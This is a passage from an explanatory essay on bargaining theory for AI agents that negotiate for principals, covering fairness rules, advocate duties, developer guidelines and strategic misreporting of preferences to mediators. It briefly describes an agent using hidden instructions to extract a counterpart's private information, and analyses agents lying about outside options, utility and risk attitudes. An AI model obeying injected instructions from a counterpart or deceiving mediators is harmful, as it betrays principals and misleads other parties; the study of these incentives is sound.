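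Stastny and colleagues prove that when each agent holds to the rule that favours its own principal, neither can get more than it would have got under its counterpart's rule. This follows from assuming that each rule describes an equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from it alone. If player 1's agent could get more than 2 by sticking to Bach against a partner who follows the Stravinsky rule, player 1 would gain by breaking the Stravinsky rule, and that rule would not be an equilibrium. So two firm agents can get at most (2, 1), compared with (4, 1) or (2, 2) if one gives way. An agent that does better against firm counterparts does so by making concessions that they can exploit.

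Two agents with different rules can also do much worse. Stastny and colleagues show that, in a class of repeated games, they can end up punishing each other for the rest of the game.

### Later tests on language models

The networks of 2021 couldn't discuss their differences. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about principles, such as which of the axioms behind the bargaining solutions to accept. Language models can do this, but experiments on them have so far tested the idea only indirectly.

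*FAIRGAME* (2025) had language models play a repeated version of the concert game, usually called the Battle of the Sexes. Every model coordinated better over the rounds, but Claude 3.5 ended close to perfect while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated, and those models are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), and a second version that reverses them to check whether a model just prefers one label. With those payoffs the game is symmetric, so taking turns would satisfy every impartial rule. Good results would show that agents can coordinate, but not that they can settle a dispute about what is fair.

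*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer, because its language-model agents negotiated allocations after some of them were given an ethical framework to follow. The frameworks influenced the outcomes without determining them, and their effects didn't match their labels. An agent scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure with utilitarian instructions, but 5.541 with *prioritarian* instructions, which give extra weight to the worse-off. The paper suggests that the other agent, which had no instructions, may already have leaned towards the prioritarian view. A developer who writes a bargaining rule into a prompt therefore can't assume that the agent's deals will follow it, and the clashes seen in 2021 may be less clear-cut between language models.

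### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent needs to discourage exploitation without losing every deal with a counterpart who honestly sees fairness differently. One proposal from online forums on AI alignment is to accept unfair offers at random, but rarely enough that the counterpart does not gain, on average, by making them.

Suppose two agents are dividing ten units. The responder thinks five each is fair, but the proposer offers two and keeps eight. If the responder always accepts, the proposer gets three more units than it would from an even split. Under the forum proposal, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8, say 60%. The proposer then gets 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units on average, less than the 5 it would have got by offering an even split.

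In general, if the proposer's fair gain is Y and it demands a larger gain Y′, the responder accepts with probability

Y/Y′ − ε,

where ε is a small positive number. The proposer's average gain is Y − εY′, which falls as the demand rises. With ε = 0.025, the results are:

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5 | 5 |
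| 6 | 81% | 4.85 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 60% | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 53% | 4.78 | 0.53 |

Both sides get less when proposers ignore the policy. If proposers keep asking for 8 of the 10 units, 40% of deals fail and the average total falls to 6. The responder averages 1.2 units instead of the 2 it would get by always accepting. The responder gains only if proposers know about the policy, or learn it from experience, and make fairer offers as a result.

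That may be easier for software than for people. A company can publish a policy for millions of agents, and counterparts can check it against the agents' record of refusals. In a single negotiation, though, a proposer who meets a refusal can't tell whether the agent drew a random number or wanted more. Language models have also tended to do the opposite, accepting most offers in the experiments of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025).

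The policy treats honest disagreement the same way as greed. Suppose Ben's agent sincerely favours the egalitarian solution and proposes 6.7 weekends for him, while Ana's agent favours Kalai–Smorodinsky, which would give him 4.4. Ana's agent then accepts just under two-thirds of the time. In the other summers, the cabin stands empty even though neither agent was trying to take advantage of the other.

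If both agents use the policy and can discuss their standards, they can waste less. Under the forum proposal, they settle on an outcome in which each gets slightly less than the other's rule would have given it. Ana then gets just under 3.3 weekends and Ben just under 4.4, and a little over two go unused. These shares are almost exactly the most that Stastny and colleagues' limit allows two firm agents. The waste ensures that neither side gains by insisting on its own rule when it could have accepted the other's.

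The calculation uses a ratio of the proposer's own gains, so the agents don't need a common scale of utility. But the responder has to know how much the proposer would gain, and the proposer has a motive to understate it.

If a party has made threats, a failed deal can do harm beyond the missed gains. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to limit that harm in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is something extra that a principal tells the agent to care about, such as preventing anyone from burning money. A counterpart can then threaten to burn its own money instead of threatening to spend it on hurting the principal. If the counterpart carries out this threat, the principal is unharmed. The agent has to respond to both kinds of threat equally, or the counterpart will go back to the harmful kind. Oesterheld and colleagues tested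 four ways to do this and found that simple prompting did worse than fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding (extra software around the model). This technique makes failure less harmful, but it doesn't help Ana and Ben agree on how many weekends each should get.

### The agent as advocate

Ana might object to this, because she wanted weekends at the cabin and her agent may turn down three of them to discourage demands from people she will never meet. Her agent works for her, unlike an arbitrator, who owes something to both parties.

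Human representatives generally have duties that reflect this. A lawyer or broker usually owes the client *fiduciary* duties, which include acting loyally in the client's interests, following the client's instructions and avoiding undisclosed conflicts of interest. If Ana's agent privately adopted the egalitarian solution, she would get 3.3 weekends when she might have had five under the Nash solution. A human representative who gave up those weekends without asking her would have to justify the decision.

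On this view, society can still demand fairness, but it should demand it of the procedure. A platform can limit what agents may do, and the law can punish deception or coercion. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) gives a technical reason for imposing limits on the procedure. It cites research in which further training to maximise reward destroyed the balance between two negotiating programs, and other research in which changes to the training largely restored it. The paper concludes that training alone can't reliably secure fair outcomes, so the system should enforce constraints during the negotiation. Enforcing them would still require someone to decide which outcomes count as fair.

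Courts are still working out what an AI agent is in law. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. A judge blocked Comet from Amazon's store, but a US appeals court overturned the order in August 2026. The court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. The case continues, and it concerns access to a website, not loyalty in bargaining. Still, the court's reasoning fits the view of an agent as an extension of its principal better than the view of it as a neutral party.

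Manchon also mentions RealPage, a company whose software landlords used to set rents. The US Justice Department sued it for taking part in coordination among the landlords, and a proposed settlement would bar it from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. So the law can be applied to the designer of a shared system as well as its users. It is less helpful to Ana and Ben, because courts generally enforce a lopsided bargain between competent adults if nobody lied, threatened or broke some specific rule, and a dispute over meeting times will never reach court. If fairness were left to the law, many small negotiations would in practice have no standard of fairness.

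### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It uses "principal" more broadly than bargaining theory does, to cover Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. It also describes a case in which Claude negotiates for one person against an agent that represents someone else. That agent is not one of Claude's principals, even if it is another copy of Claude.

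In such a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation." Claude should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous too, doesn't have to follow its instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it acts in bad faith. This is close to the advocate's position, but it limits the methods an advocate may use. It doesn't specify how to divide the gains. Ana's agent could hold out for seven weekends and still be honest, and it's unclear whether being "considerate" would rule out holding out for nine.

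OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a *chain of command* that determines whose instructions take priority. Users and developers can override some default behaviours but not the most basic rules. OpenAI also warns that a third party might mislead the assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for instance through malicious instructions hidden on a website. An opposing agent could try the same thing. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which one agent used hidden instructions to try to trick another into revealing private information. An agent that took instructions from its counterpart would be no use as an advocate, whatever its view of fairness.

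Anthropic has already run agents as advocates. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each volunteer about asking prices and preferred negotiating style, and Anthropic wrote the answers into the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then bargained over whatever the instructions left open.

Anthropic seems to regard the question as unsettled. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had consulted law firms about how agents should represent people. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company was trying to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the result should be reasonable. One idea was to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how to make it wary of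 other agents without making it paranoid. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) adds that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details rest on unnamed sources.

If the reports are accurate, lawyers are a more complicated model than the advocate's position suggests. They take one side, but professional rules forbid them to lie to the other side about important facts, and they must pass examinations before they can practise. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers drew a similar comparison with American stockbrokers, who must hold a licence and seek the best available price for a client. The researchers suggested that AI agents might also need certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

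A contest between advocates is much easier to defend as fair when they are about equally capable. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources, the gap in bargaining power could widen.

### When two advocates meet

Even a principal who cares only about the result has a reason to limit an agent's loyalty. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose a moderate agent or a firm one. Two moderate agents agree on five weekends each. A firm agent gets seven against a moderate one. Two firm agents settle on five each 70% of the time, but otherwise they fail to agree and nobody uses the cabin.

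| | Ben's agent is moderate | Ben's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent is moderate** | 5 weekends each | Ana 3, Ben 7 |
| **Ana's agent is firm** | Ana 7, Ben 3 | 3.5 each on average |

Ana does better with a firm agent whatever Ben chooses. It gets her seven weekends instead of five if Ben's agent is moderate, and an average of 3.5 instead of three if Ben's agent is firm. Ben is in the same position, so they both send firm agents and average 3.5 weekends each, when moderate agents would have given them five. If two firm agents failed to agree more than 40% of the time, Ana would prefer a moderate agent against Ben's firm one, and each principal would want to commit to firmness first.

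The numbers are invented, but failures like these occurred in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments. How much a language-model agent gains or loses by being firm is a separate question. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, ruthless instructions produced only a slight advantage.

An advocate can therefore recommend a shared rule purely because it benefits the client. If Ana and Ben both agree to the Nash solution before they send their agents, each expects five weekends instead of 3.5. Ana's agent doesn't betray her by accepting that limit, just as a lawyer doesn't betray a client by advising arbitration. The agreement needs to be enforced, though, because each side would still prefer to send a firm agent against a counterpart that follows the agreement.

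Agreeing on a rule early also helps. Once Ana knows the details of the dispute, she will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives her 5.6 weekends, to the Nash solution's five or the egalitarian solution's 3.3. Ben's order of preference is the reverse, so if they argue about the rule, they are still arguing about the weekends. Colleagues who expect to schedule hundreds of meetings don't yet know who will need the favour each time, and may find it easier to accept one rule for all of them. Strangers usually can't agree on a rule in advance unless a platform provides one, or provides a single mediator for both sides.

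Without a prior agreement, a principal could still tell an advocate which compromises are acceptable, perhaps in the signed document that Anthropic reportedly considered. Ana might authorise her agent to open with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, accept the Nash solution if Ben's agent proposes it, and ask her before going lower. Her agent would then have a small set of rules, like the adaptable agents of 2021, but Ana would have chosen them. It would also share their weakness, because if Ben's agent learned that Ana would accept five weekends each, it would have no reason to offer her 5.6.

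## Which solutions can be gamed by misreporting preferences

Even if Ana and Ben agree on a rule before they send their agents, the agents can still cheat, because the rule calculates the split from numbers that each agent reports for its own side. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. None of the five rules applied to the cabin is strategy-proof, and the kind of lie that helps an agent depends on the rule.

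An agent can lie about what its principal would have without a deal (the disagreement point), the most its principal could gain (the ideal point), the unit it uses to measure utility, and its principal's attitude to risk. An honest mistake about any of these can change the outcome as much as a lie, but only a lie lets the agent choose whom the change favors.

### What a lie is worth at the cabin

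Suppose Ana's agent reports her preferences truthfully, Ben's agent may misreport his, and a mediator applies the rule to both reports. The table shows how many weekends Ben gets. The plain utilitarian rule considers only agreements that, judging by the reports, are at least as good as no deal for both parties.

| Bargaining solution | Ben's agent is honest | Invents an alternative worth 3 weekends | Claims Ben can use all ten | Halves the value of a weekend to Ben |
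|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Egalitarian | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Plain utilitarian | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative utilitarian | 8 | 8 | any split ties | 8 |

Ben could, for example, pretend that a friend has offered him three weekends at a cottage. Under the Nash solution the product becomes 2(10 − *b*)(*b* − 3), which is largest when Ben gets *b* = 6.5 weekends. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each person the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. The lie also shrinks Ana's greatest possible gain, because the mediator now believes that Ben needs at least three weekends. The fractions are equal when (10 − *b*)/7 = (*b* − 3)/5, so Ben gets *b* = 71/12. The egalitarian solution sets 2(10 − *b*) equal to *b* − 3, which gives *b* = 23/3. The plain utilitarian rule gives Ben the three weekends he pretends to have elsewhere, and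 the relative version already gives him all he can use without the lie.

How much this lie helps Ben also depends on how the mediator treats outside options. In the turn-taking model of Binmore and colleagues, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining. A mediator that followed this model would ignore a cottage worth three weekends, because Ben would get five by bargaining anyway. Ben's agent would have to invent a better outside option, such as a cottage worth six weekends, in which case Ben would get six.

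Claiming that Ben can use all ten weekends helps him only under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under the relative utilitarian rule it could lose him weekends, because that rule favors whoever claims to be able to use fewer. Ana's agent can exploit this by claiming that she can use only seven. Each weekend then counts as a seventh of her range and an eighth of Ben's, so the rule gives her seven weekends and Ben three, instead of the two she would get if her agent told the truth. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky the same claim would cut her share from 5.6 weekends to 4.7.

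Lying about the unit changes the outcome only under the two rules that compare Ana's gains with Ben's. If Ben's agent says a weekend is worth only half a unit to him, the egalitarian solution gives him eight weekends, because 8 × ½ equals the 4 units Ana gets from her two. The plain utilitarian rule rewards exaggeration instead, so Ben gets all eight weekends he can use if his agent says each is worth 3 units.

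### When both agents lie

Ana's agent can invent an alternative too. If the agents claim alternatives worth *m* weekends to Ben and *n* to Ana, the Nash solution gives Ben (10 + *m* − *n*)/2. Each agent therefore does best to claim as much as it can without pushing the total above ten. If the total exceeds ten, no deal seems to benefit both sides and the cabin stands empty. Suppose Ana's agent claims three and Ben's claims seven. Only one agreement satisfies both claims, so every rule that gives each side at least its claim must select it, and neither agent can gain by changing its claim alone. The same is true of claims of five and five. The agents are back in Nash's demand game of 1953, and their claims determine the split whichever of these rules they use.

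A mediator can avoid this if everyone can see what happens without a deal, as when neither party can use the cabin without the other's consent. Lies about the ideal point and the unit then lead to a more orderly result. Under the relative utilitarian rule, Ben's agent can answer Ana's claim of seven by saying that Ben can use only six, which gives him six and leaves her four. Ana's agent can reply that she can use only five. The undercutting stops there, because an agent that claims four gets only four, and each party ends up with five weekends.

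Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ben's agent claims he can use all ten weekends, which also leads to five each. Under the egalitarian rule, each agent keeps lowering its reported values below the other's. If the platform sets a minimum value, both report it, and the split is again five each. When the agents were honest, these rules gave Ben between 4.4 and 8 weekends. Under the plain utilitarian rule, both agents raise their reported values to the highest the platform allows, and then every split has the same total value.

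### Hiding a fear of risk

Ana and Ben have so far been neutral about risk. Suppose instead that Ben's utility for *b* weekends is proportional to √*b*, up to his limit of eight. He is then indifferent between two weekends for certain and a coin flip between eight and none. For the rules that need a common scale, no weekends still count as 0 and eight as 8.

| Bargaining solution | Ben's agent reports his fear of risk | Ben's agent pretends he is neutral |
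|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.3 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Plain utilitarian | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative utilitarian | 3.1 | 8 |

A risk-averse Ben gets much of his possible utility from the first few weekends, so most of the rules treat him as easy to satisfy. The exception is the plain utilitarian rule, which gives him half a weekend when his agent is honest, because his first hours at the cabin add more utility than Ana's last ones.

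Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party to a two-person negotiation does better if its opponent becomes more risk-averse but still ranks the outcomes the same way. This is Kıbrıs's summary of a general result that Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler established in 1981. When the parties are dividing goods, each therefore has a reason to seem less risk-averse than it is.

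Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that when two people divide a single good under the Nash solution, the best lie is to claim to be risk neutral. At the Nash division, a small transfer raises one person's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Suppose Ana and Ben have five weekends each. If Ben's agent reports that he is risk neutral, a tenth of a weekend is worth 2% to both, so the mediator leaves the division alone. If his agent reports a utility of √*b* for *b* weekends, an extra tenth would raise Ben's utility by only about 1%, so the mediator moves weekends to Ana.

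More generally, adding a small amount *t* to a share of *b* raises a risk-neutral person's utility by the proportion *t*/*b*, and a risk-averse person's by at most that much. An agent therefore gets the largest share it can by reporting that its person is risk-neutral, whatever the other agent reports. Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*. If both agents follow it, the parties divide the good equally.

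This result assumes that agents are not allowed to claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003) argues in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that an agent willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming to be risk-neutral, at least when no arbitrator can restrict its reports. The Nash solution guarantees each party at least half of the greatest utility it reports. If Ana's agent says that six weekends give her only half of her greatest utility, no agreement compatible with this guarantee can give her less than six.

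Gómez assumes that when the two reports do not fit together into a convex feasible set, a coin toss awards everything to one side. Any efficient division that both parties truly like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. If one party is risk-neutral and the other's utility is the square root of its share, the risk-averse party could get anything from a quarter to half of the goods. The agent that commits to a report first can choose its favourite division in that range. Restricting the reports always gives the risk-averse party half, which Gómez considers a bias in its favour because only that party has room to lie.

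A fear of risk can also help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave someone worse off than no deal. Suppose Ben gets his weekends only if he takes responsibility for the cabin's old boiler, which might cost him more than the weekends are worth. The more he fears that, the more weekends Ana has to offer before he will sign. Martin Osborne analysed a different model, in which the parties do not know each other's preferences and each waits for the other to give in. In that model, a bargainer may want to seem more afraid of risk than it is. An agent instructed always to act fearless would therefore sometimes hurt its principal.

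### Why lying can erase the differences between rules

When there are several goods, agents can also lie about which ones their principals prefer. An agent's best report then depends on what the other side reports, so theorists look for equilibria.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) connects these equilibria to an imaginary market in which both parties have the same budget of tokens and prices are set so that together they want to buy exactly what is available. The resulting division is called an *equal-income competitive allocation*. In the cabin and boat example, Ana values a cabin weekend at 2 and a boat weekend at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. If each has ten tokens and every weekend costs one token, Ana buys all ten cabin weekends, Ben buys all ten boat weekends, and each gains 20.

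Sobel proved that any such allocation, calculated from the parties' true preferences and with nobody allowed to buy more of a good than exists, is an equilibrium outcome under a class of rules that includes both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the example, both agents claim that a cabin weekend and a boat weekend are worth the same to their principals. The reported feasible set is then a triangle, and both rules give each party ten weekends. The reports don't determine which ten, so the agents can separately ask for the ones their principals really want.

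Neither agent can improve on this by changing its report. Both rules guarantee Ben at least half of his reported maximum, which is ten weekends, so Ana can't get more than the other ten, and she already has the ten she likes best. The lies bring both agents to 20, which removes the small advantage Ana would have had under Kalai–Smorodinsky if both had reported honestly.

*Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel) extends the result to the relative utilitarian rule, for any number of parties. It also gives conditions under which no other outcomes are equilibria when nobody randomises their reports. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to people who bring their own goods, under every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal.

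The reason is easiest to see if Ana owns the boat and Ben owns the cabin. When both agents claim to value the two kinds of weekend equally, trade seems to benefit no one. Every rule of this kind must then give each party ten weekends, in any mix of the two kinds, because anything less would leave someone worse off according to the reports. The agents break the tie between these mixes by swapping the boat for the cabin. The rules differ in how they divide the gains from a deal, and the agents have hidden all the gains by misreporting.

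If agents lie this skilfully, it matters little which of these rules a platform announces. But the theorems show only that the market outcome is one equilibrium. Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria with more complicated reports, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can produce inefficient results. To reach the market outcome, two agents that have never met must pretend to have the same exchange rate between cabin and boat. The argument also assumes that the goods are divisible and that nobody can lie about what happens if there is no deal.

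A platform could reduce the confusion by accepting only simple reports, such as a fixed number of points per weekend. Kıbrıs shows that when the parties exchange private goods, any equilibrium between two such reports produces a market allocation. This result doesn't always hold for something they share, such as a repaired roof.

### A lie that needs only yes and no

The Nash solution is not strategy-proof, even if a platform asks people only which options are acceptable. Aziz and Brown (2020) proved this in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*. Their example has five people and five items, which could be appointments on the five days of a working week. Everyone must get one appointment. A suitable day is worth 1 and any other day 0. The procedure may use lotteries, and the disagreement point is a completely random assignment.

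Only Monday suits Ana and Ben, only Tuesday suits Cleo and Dan, and any of the other three days suits Eve. If everyone is honest, Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting Monday. Now suppose Ben's agent says that Tuesday would suit him too. A random assignment then seems to give him a suitable day 40% of the time instead of 20%, so his disagreement point rises.

With yes-or-no preferences, the Nash solution makes the smallest gains over disagreement as large as possible. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are competing for two days, so their chances of a suitable day add up to 200%. Their reported disagreement chances add up to 100%, so each person gains 25 percentage points. This gives Ben a 65% chance of a day he reported as suitable, and the others 45% each. Ben's 65% is made up of a 55% chance of Monday and a 10% chance of Tuesday. His real chance of a suitable day rises from 50% to 55%, and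 Ana's chance falls by the same amount.

The trick works only because of how this rule sets the disagreement point. If everyone gets zero utility without a deal and people can receive different amounts, maximising the product of utilities is strategy-proof for yes-or-no preferences. It is no longer strategy-proof when people can report other values. In another of Aziz and Brown's examples, a person values one good at 10 and four others at 1. By claiming to value the four at 8, this person raises their true utility from 10 to 10.375.

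### Paying for honesty by throwing things away

A strategy-proof procedure removes the reward for lying, and language models seem to respond to that reward. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them on procedures that match participants using ranked lists. They mostly reported honestly under two strategy-proof procedures. Agents that knew everyone's preferences and the number of places misreported strategically under the Boston mechanism, which favours those who rank a place first. They also lied under another procedure that is not strategy-proof, but those lies often backfired.

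Economists usually make honesty worthwhile with payments. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, replaced payments with waste. Their *partial allocation* mechanism divides a common stock of goods by the Nash solution and then lets each person keep only a fraction of their share. With two people, the fraction Ana keeps is

(Ben's value for his Nash share) / (Ben's value for everything).

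If Ana were absent, Ben would get everything, so the fraction is smaller the more he loses from her presence. With more people, the formula divides the product of everyone else's values with Ana present by the product of their values without her.

Ana's payoff is this fraction times her true value for her Nash share. Multiplying the two makes the top the Nash product calculated with her true values, and her report can't affect the bottom. The mechanism chooses the division with the largest product of reported values, so it maximises her payoff if she reports honestly. This holds whatever Ben reports.

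Dividing the cabin alone is the worst case for two people. The mechanism assumes that doubling everything a person receives doubles its value to them, so suppose Ben can use all ten weekends. The Nash solution gives Ana and Ben five weekends each, but each keeps only half, and the cabin stands empty for the other five. If the boat is available too, each would gain 20 under the Nash solution and 30 from having everything, so each keeps two-thirds of their share and gains 13.3.

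Ana and Ben would do better to split the cabin and the boat evenly without asking anyone's preferences. That also gives nobody a reason to lie, wastes nothing and gives each of them 15. Cole and colleagues' mechanism becomes worthwhile when tastes differ more. Suppose Ana values a cabin weekend at 9 and a boat weekend at 1, and Ben the reverse. Under the mechanism, each keeps 90% of a share worth 90, or 81, compared with 50 from an even split.

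The mechanism has a clearer advantage in large groups. It guarantees everyone at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value of their Nash share, however many people take part, while an equal split among ten people guarantees only a tenth. But the discarded goods must stay unused, which Ana and Ben would find hard as friends with an empty cabin. If they expected to share the empty weekends later, they would again have a reason to lie.

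No strategy-proof procedure can do very much better in general. Cole and colleagues prove that none can guarantee two people more than three-quarters of the value of their Nash shares, and that this limit falls towards half as the group grows. Suppose Ana and Ben divide many goods, and each has a different favourite that they value as much as all the other goods combined. The Nash solution gives each person their favourite and about half of the rest, which they value at about three-quarters of the total.

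Ana's agent could pretend that she has no favourite. The Nash solution would then give Ben his favourite and Ana almost everything else. A procedure that guaranteed each principal at least 80% of their Nash share would have to give Ana about 80% of that. If this included 80% of her real favourite, lying would get her about 80% of the total value by her real preferences. To keep both agents honest, the procedure would have to give both principals that much in the original problem. But no division can give both more than 75%, because the Nash solution is efficient and gives each of them 75%.

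Cole and colleagues designed another mechanism that gives better guarantees when many people want each item. They suggested using it for cases like Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (2019) has the same goal for cases where each person must receive exactly one item, and compares each person's result with the Nash solution.

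### Letting some deals fail

None of these mechanisms deals with an invented cottage, because they all fix the disagreement point in advance. Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, made honest reporting a condition of the bargaining problem. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* in this sense if each side does best by telling the truth when it expects the other to do so. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires truth-telling to be best whatever the other side reports.

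Suppose only Ben knows whether he has a cottage worth three weekends. The Nash solution gives him 6.5 weekends at the cabin if he has one and 5 if he doesn't, so he would always claim to have one. When he makes that claim, a procedure could give him a 77% chance of 6.5 weekends and otherwise declare that talks have failed. A false claim would then be worth about 5 weekends (0.77 × 6.5), no more than the truth. If he does have a cottage, claiming it is worth about 5.7, because he can use the cottage when talks fail.

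The threat of failure keeps Ben honest only if the mediator carries it out, so whenever Ben really has a cottage, he and Ana lose almost a quarter of their deals. In this example, they could avoid the loss by ignoring his claim and always giving him five weekends, which he would accept because five is more than three. But if the cottage might be worth six weekends, Ben would refuse that offer whenever he had it.

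Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalised the Nash solution to choose among incentive-compatible procedures. The chosen procedure is fair and efficient measured in *virtual utility*, which adjusts a person's utility for the difficulty of keeping everyone honest. This gives a platform a principled way to weigh fairness against failed deals, but the platform has to know how likely each possible version of Ben is.

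Even when the two sides can pay each other, preventing misreporting can mean losing some worthwhile deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. In many such cases, no voluntary procedure that gives both sides an incentive to report honestly completes every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it.

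### Using what the other side knows

Waste is less necessary if Ana and Ben know each other's preferences and only the mediator doesn't. The mediator can then design a game in which each side's knowledge limits what the other can gain by misreporting. Peitler's procedure for the relative utilitarian rule works this way. Kıbrıs describes others, including a family of games by Eiichi Miyagawa (2002) that can produce any solution that maximises a well-behaved function of the parties' utilities.

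In a game by Eric van Damme (1986), each party names a bargaining solution, and the two can differ. If they lead to different agreements, the mediator removes every agreement that would give either party more than its own solution just did. The mediator then applies both solutions to the remaining agreements, and repeats the process until both lead to the same agreement.

Suppose Ana's agent names Kalai–Smorodinsky and Ben's agent names Nash. Ana's solution gives Ben 4.4 weekends at first, then about 4.7 after one round of cuts and 4.9 after the next, approaching five, because each cut lowers Ana's best possible result. Ben's solution gives him five every time, because removing options the Nash solution would not have chosen doesn't change its result. Critics attack this independence condition as unfair, but it makes the Nash solution hard to manipulate in this game. Van Damme proved that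 for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash.

These games fail if Ana's agent cannot tell whether Ben's claims are true, which is the usual situation between strangers.

### Checking the claims

A platform can also demand evidence, which is most useful against invented alternatives. For example, a booking confirmation would show that Ben's cottage exists. A calendar might support his limit of eight weekends. But no document shows how much a weekend matters to him compared with how much it matters to Ana, and the platform would have to infer his attitude to risk from his earlier choices.

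Some claims can be checked only later. In *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020) studied negotiations in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the deal, so the parties can agree on different terms for different facts. Ana and Ben's contract could give him 6.5 weekends if he produces the booking in June and five otherwise. De Clippel and colleagues propose a simple two-stage bargaining game for such contracts. Under mild conditions, the game's efficient outcomes fall within Myerson's 1984 solution as its frictions become negligible. The contract would still reward Ben for finding a real cottage that he never intends to use.

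Software could instead look for signs of lying in the conversation. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* tested this by swapping the top two priorities in negotiators' declarations while leaving the true order detectable in their dialogue. A model that read the dialogue recommended slightly better allocations than one that saw only the declarations, by 0.008 to 0.015 on the welfare measure. But it also did better when all the declarations were true, so the gain wasn't all due to catching lies. An earlier test on real negotiations had found no benefit from reading the dialogue. An agent that knows the software is reading its messages can also make them match its lie.

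## What agents know about the people they represent, and what they disclose

So far, Ana's and Ben's agents have known exactly what a weekend is worth to the people they represent. A real agent has to infer this from whatever its principal has told it, perhaps in a few minutes. Even an honest agent that applies the agreed rule correctly can get its principal a bad deal if it misunderstands what the principal wants.

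### Five minutes of conversation

In Project Swap, the market in which employees' agents traded books without money, each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes. To measure how much the agents had learned, Anthropic compared each participant's own ranking of ten books with the agent's ranking. The two agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it would make trades unreliable. Suppose each person is equally likely to prefer either book in a proposed swap, and each agent judges its own principal's preference with 61% accuracy. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, only about 37% of the swaps they both approve would please both people. In 48%, one person would get the book they like less, and in 15% both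 would. These figures may overstate the harm, because an agent is most likely to confuse books that its principal likes about equally, and those mistakes matter little to the principal.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well once trading began. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, so interviewing those people for longer might have helped more than improving the agents' haggling.

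Barter makes the interview harder because people have no number, comparable to a minimum price, for how much they would enjoy a novel. In Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, a seller could give the agent a minimum price, and that one number determined which offers were acceptable.

### What each rule needs to know

An agent can decide whether to accept a swap if it has an accurate ranking of the outcomes its principal prefers. To divide weekends using one of the bargaining solutions, it also needs to know how strongly its principal prefers one outcome to another. Ben can actually use eight weekends at the cabin and is neutral about risk. The next table shows what he would get if his agent made an honest mistake about him.

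| Bargaining solution | No mistake | Agent thinks Ben can use only six weekends | Agent thinks Ben is risk-averse (utility proportional to √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.4 | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| Egalitarian | 6.7 | 6 | 6.4 |
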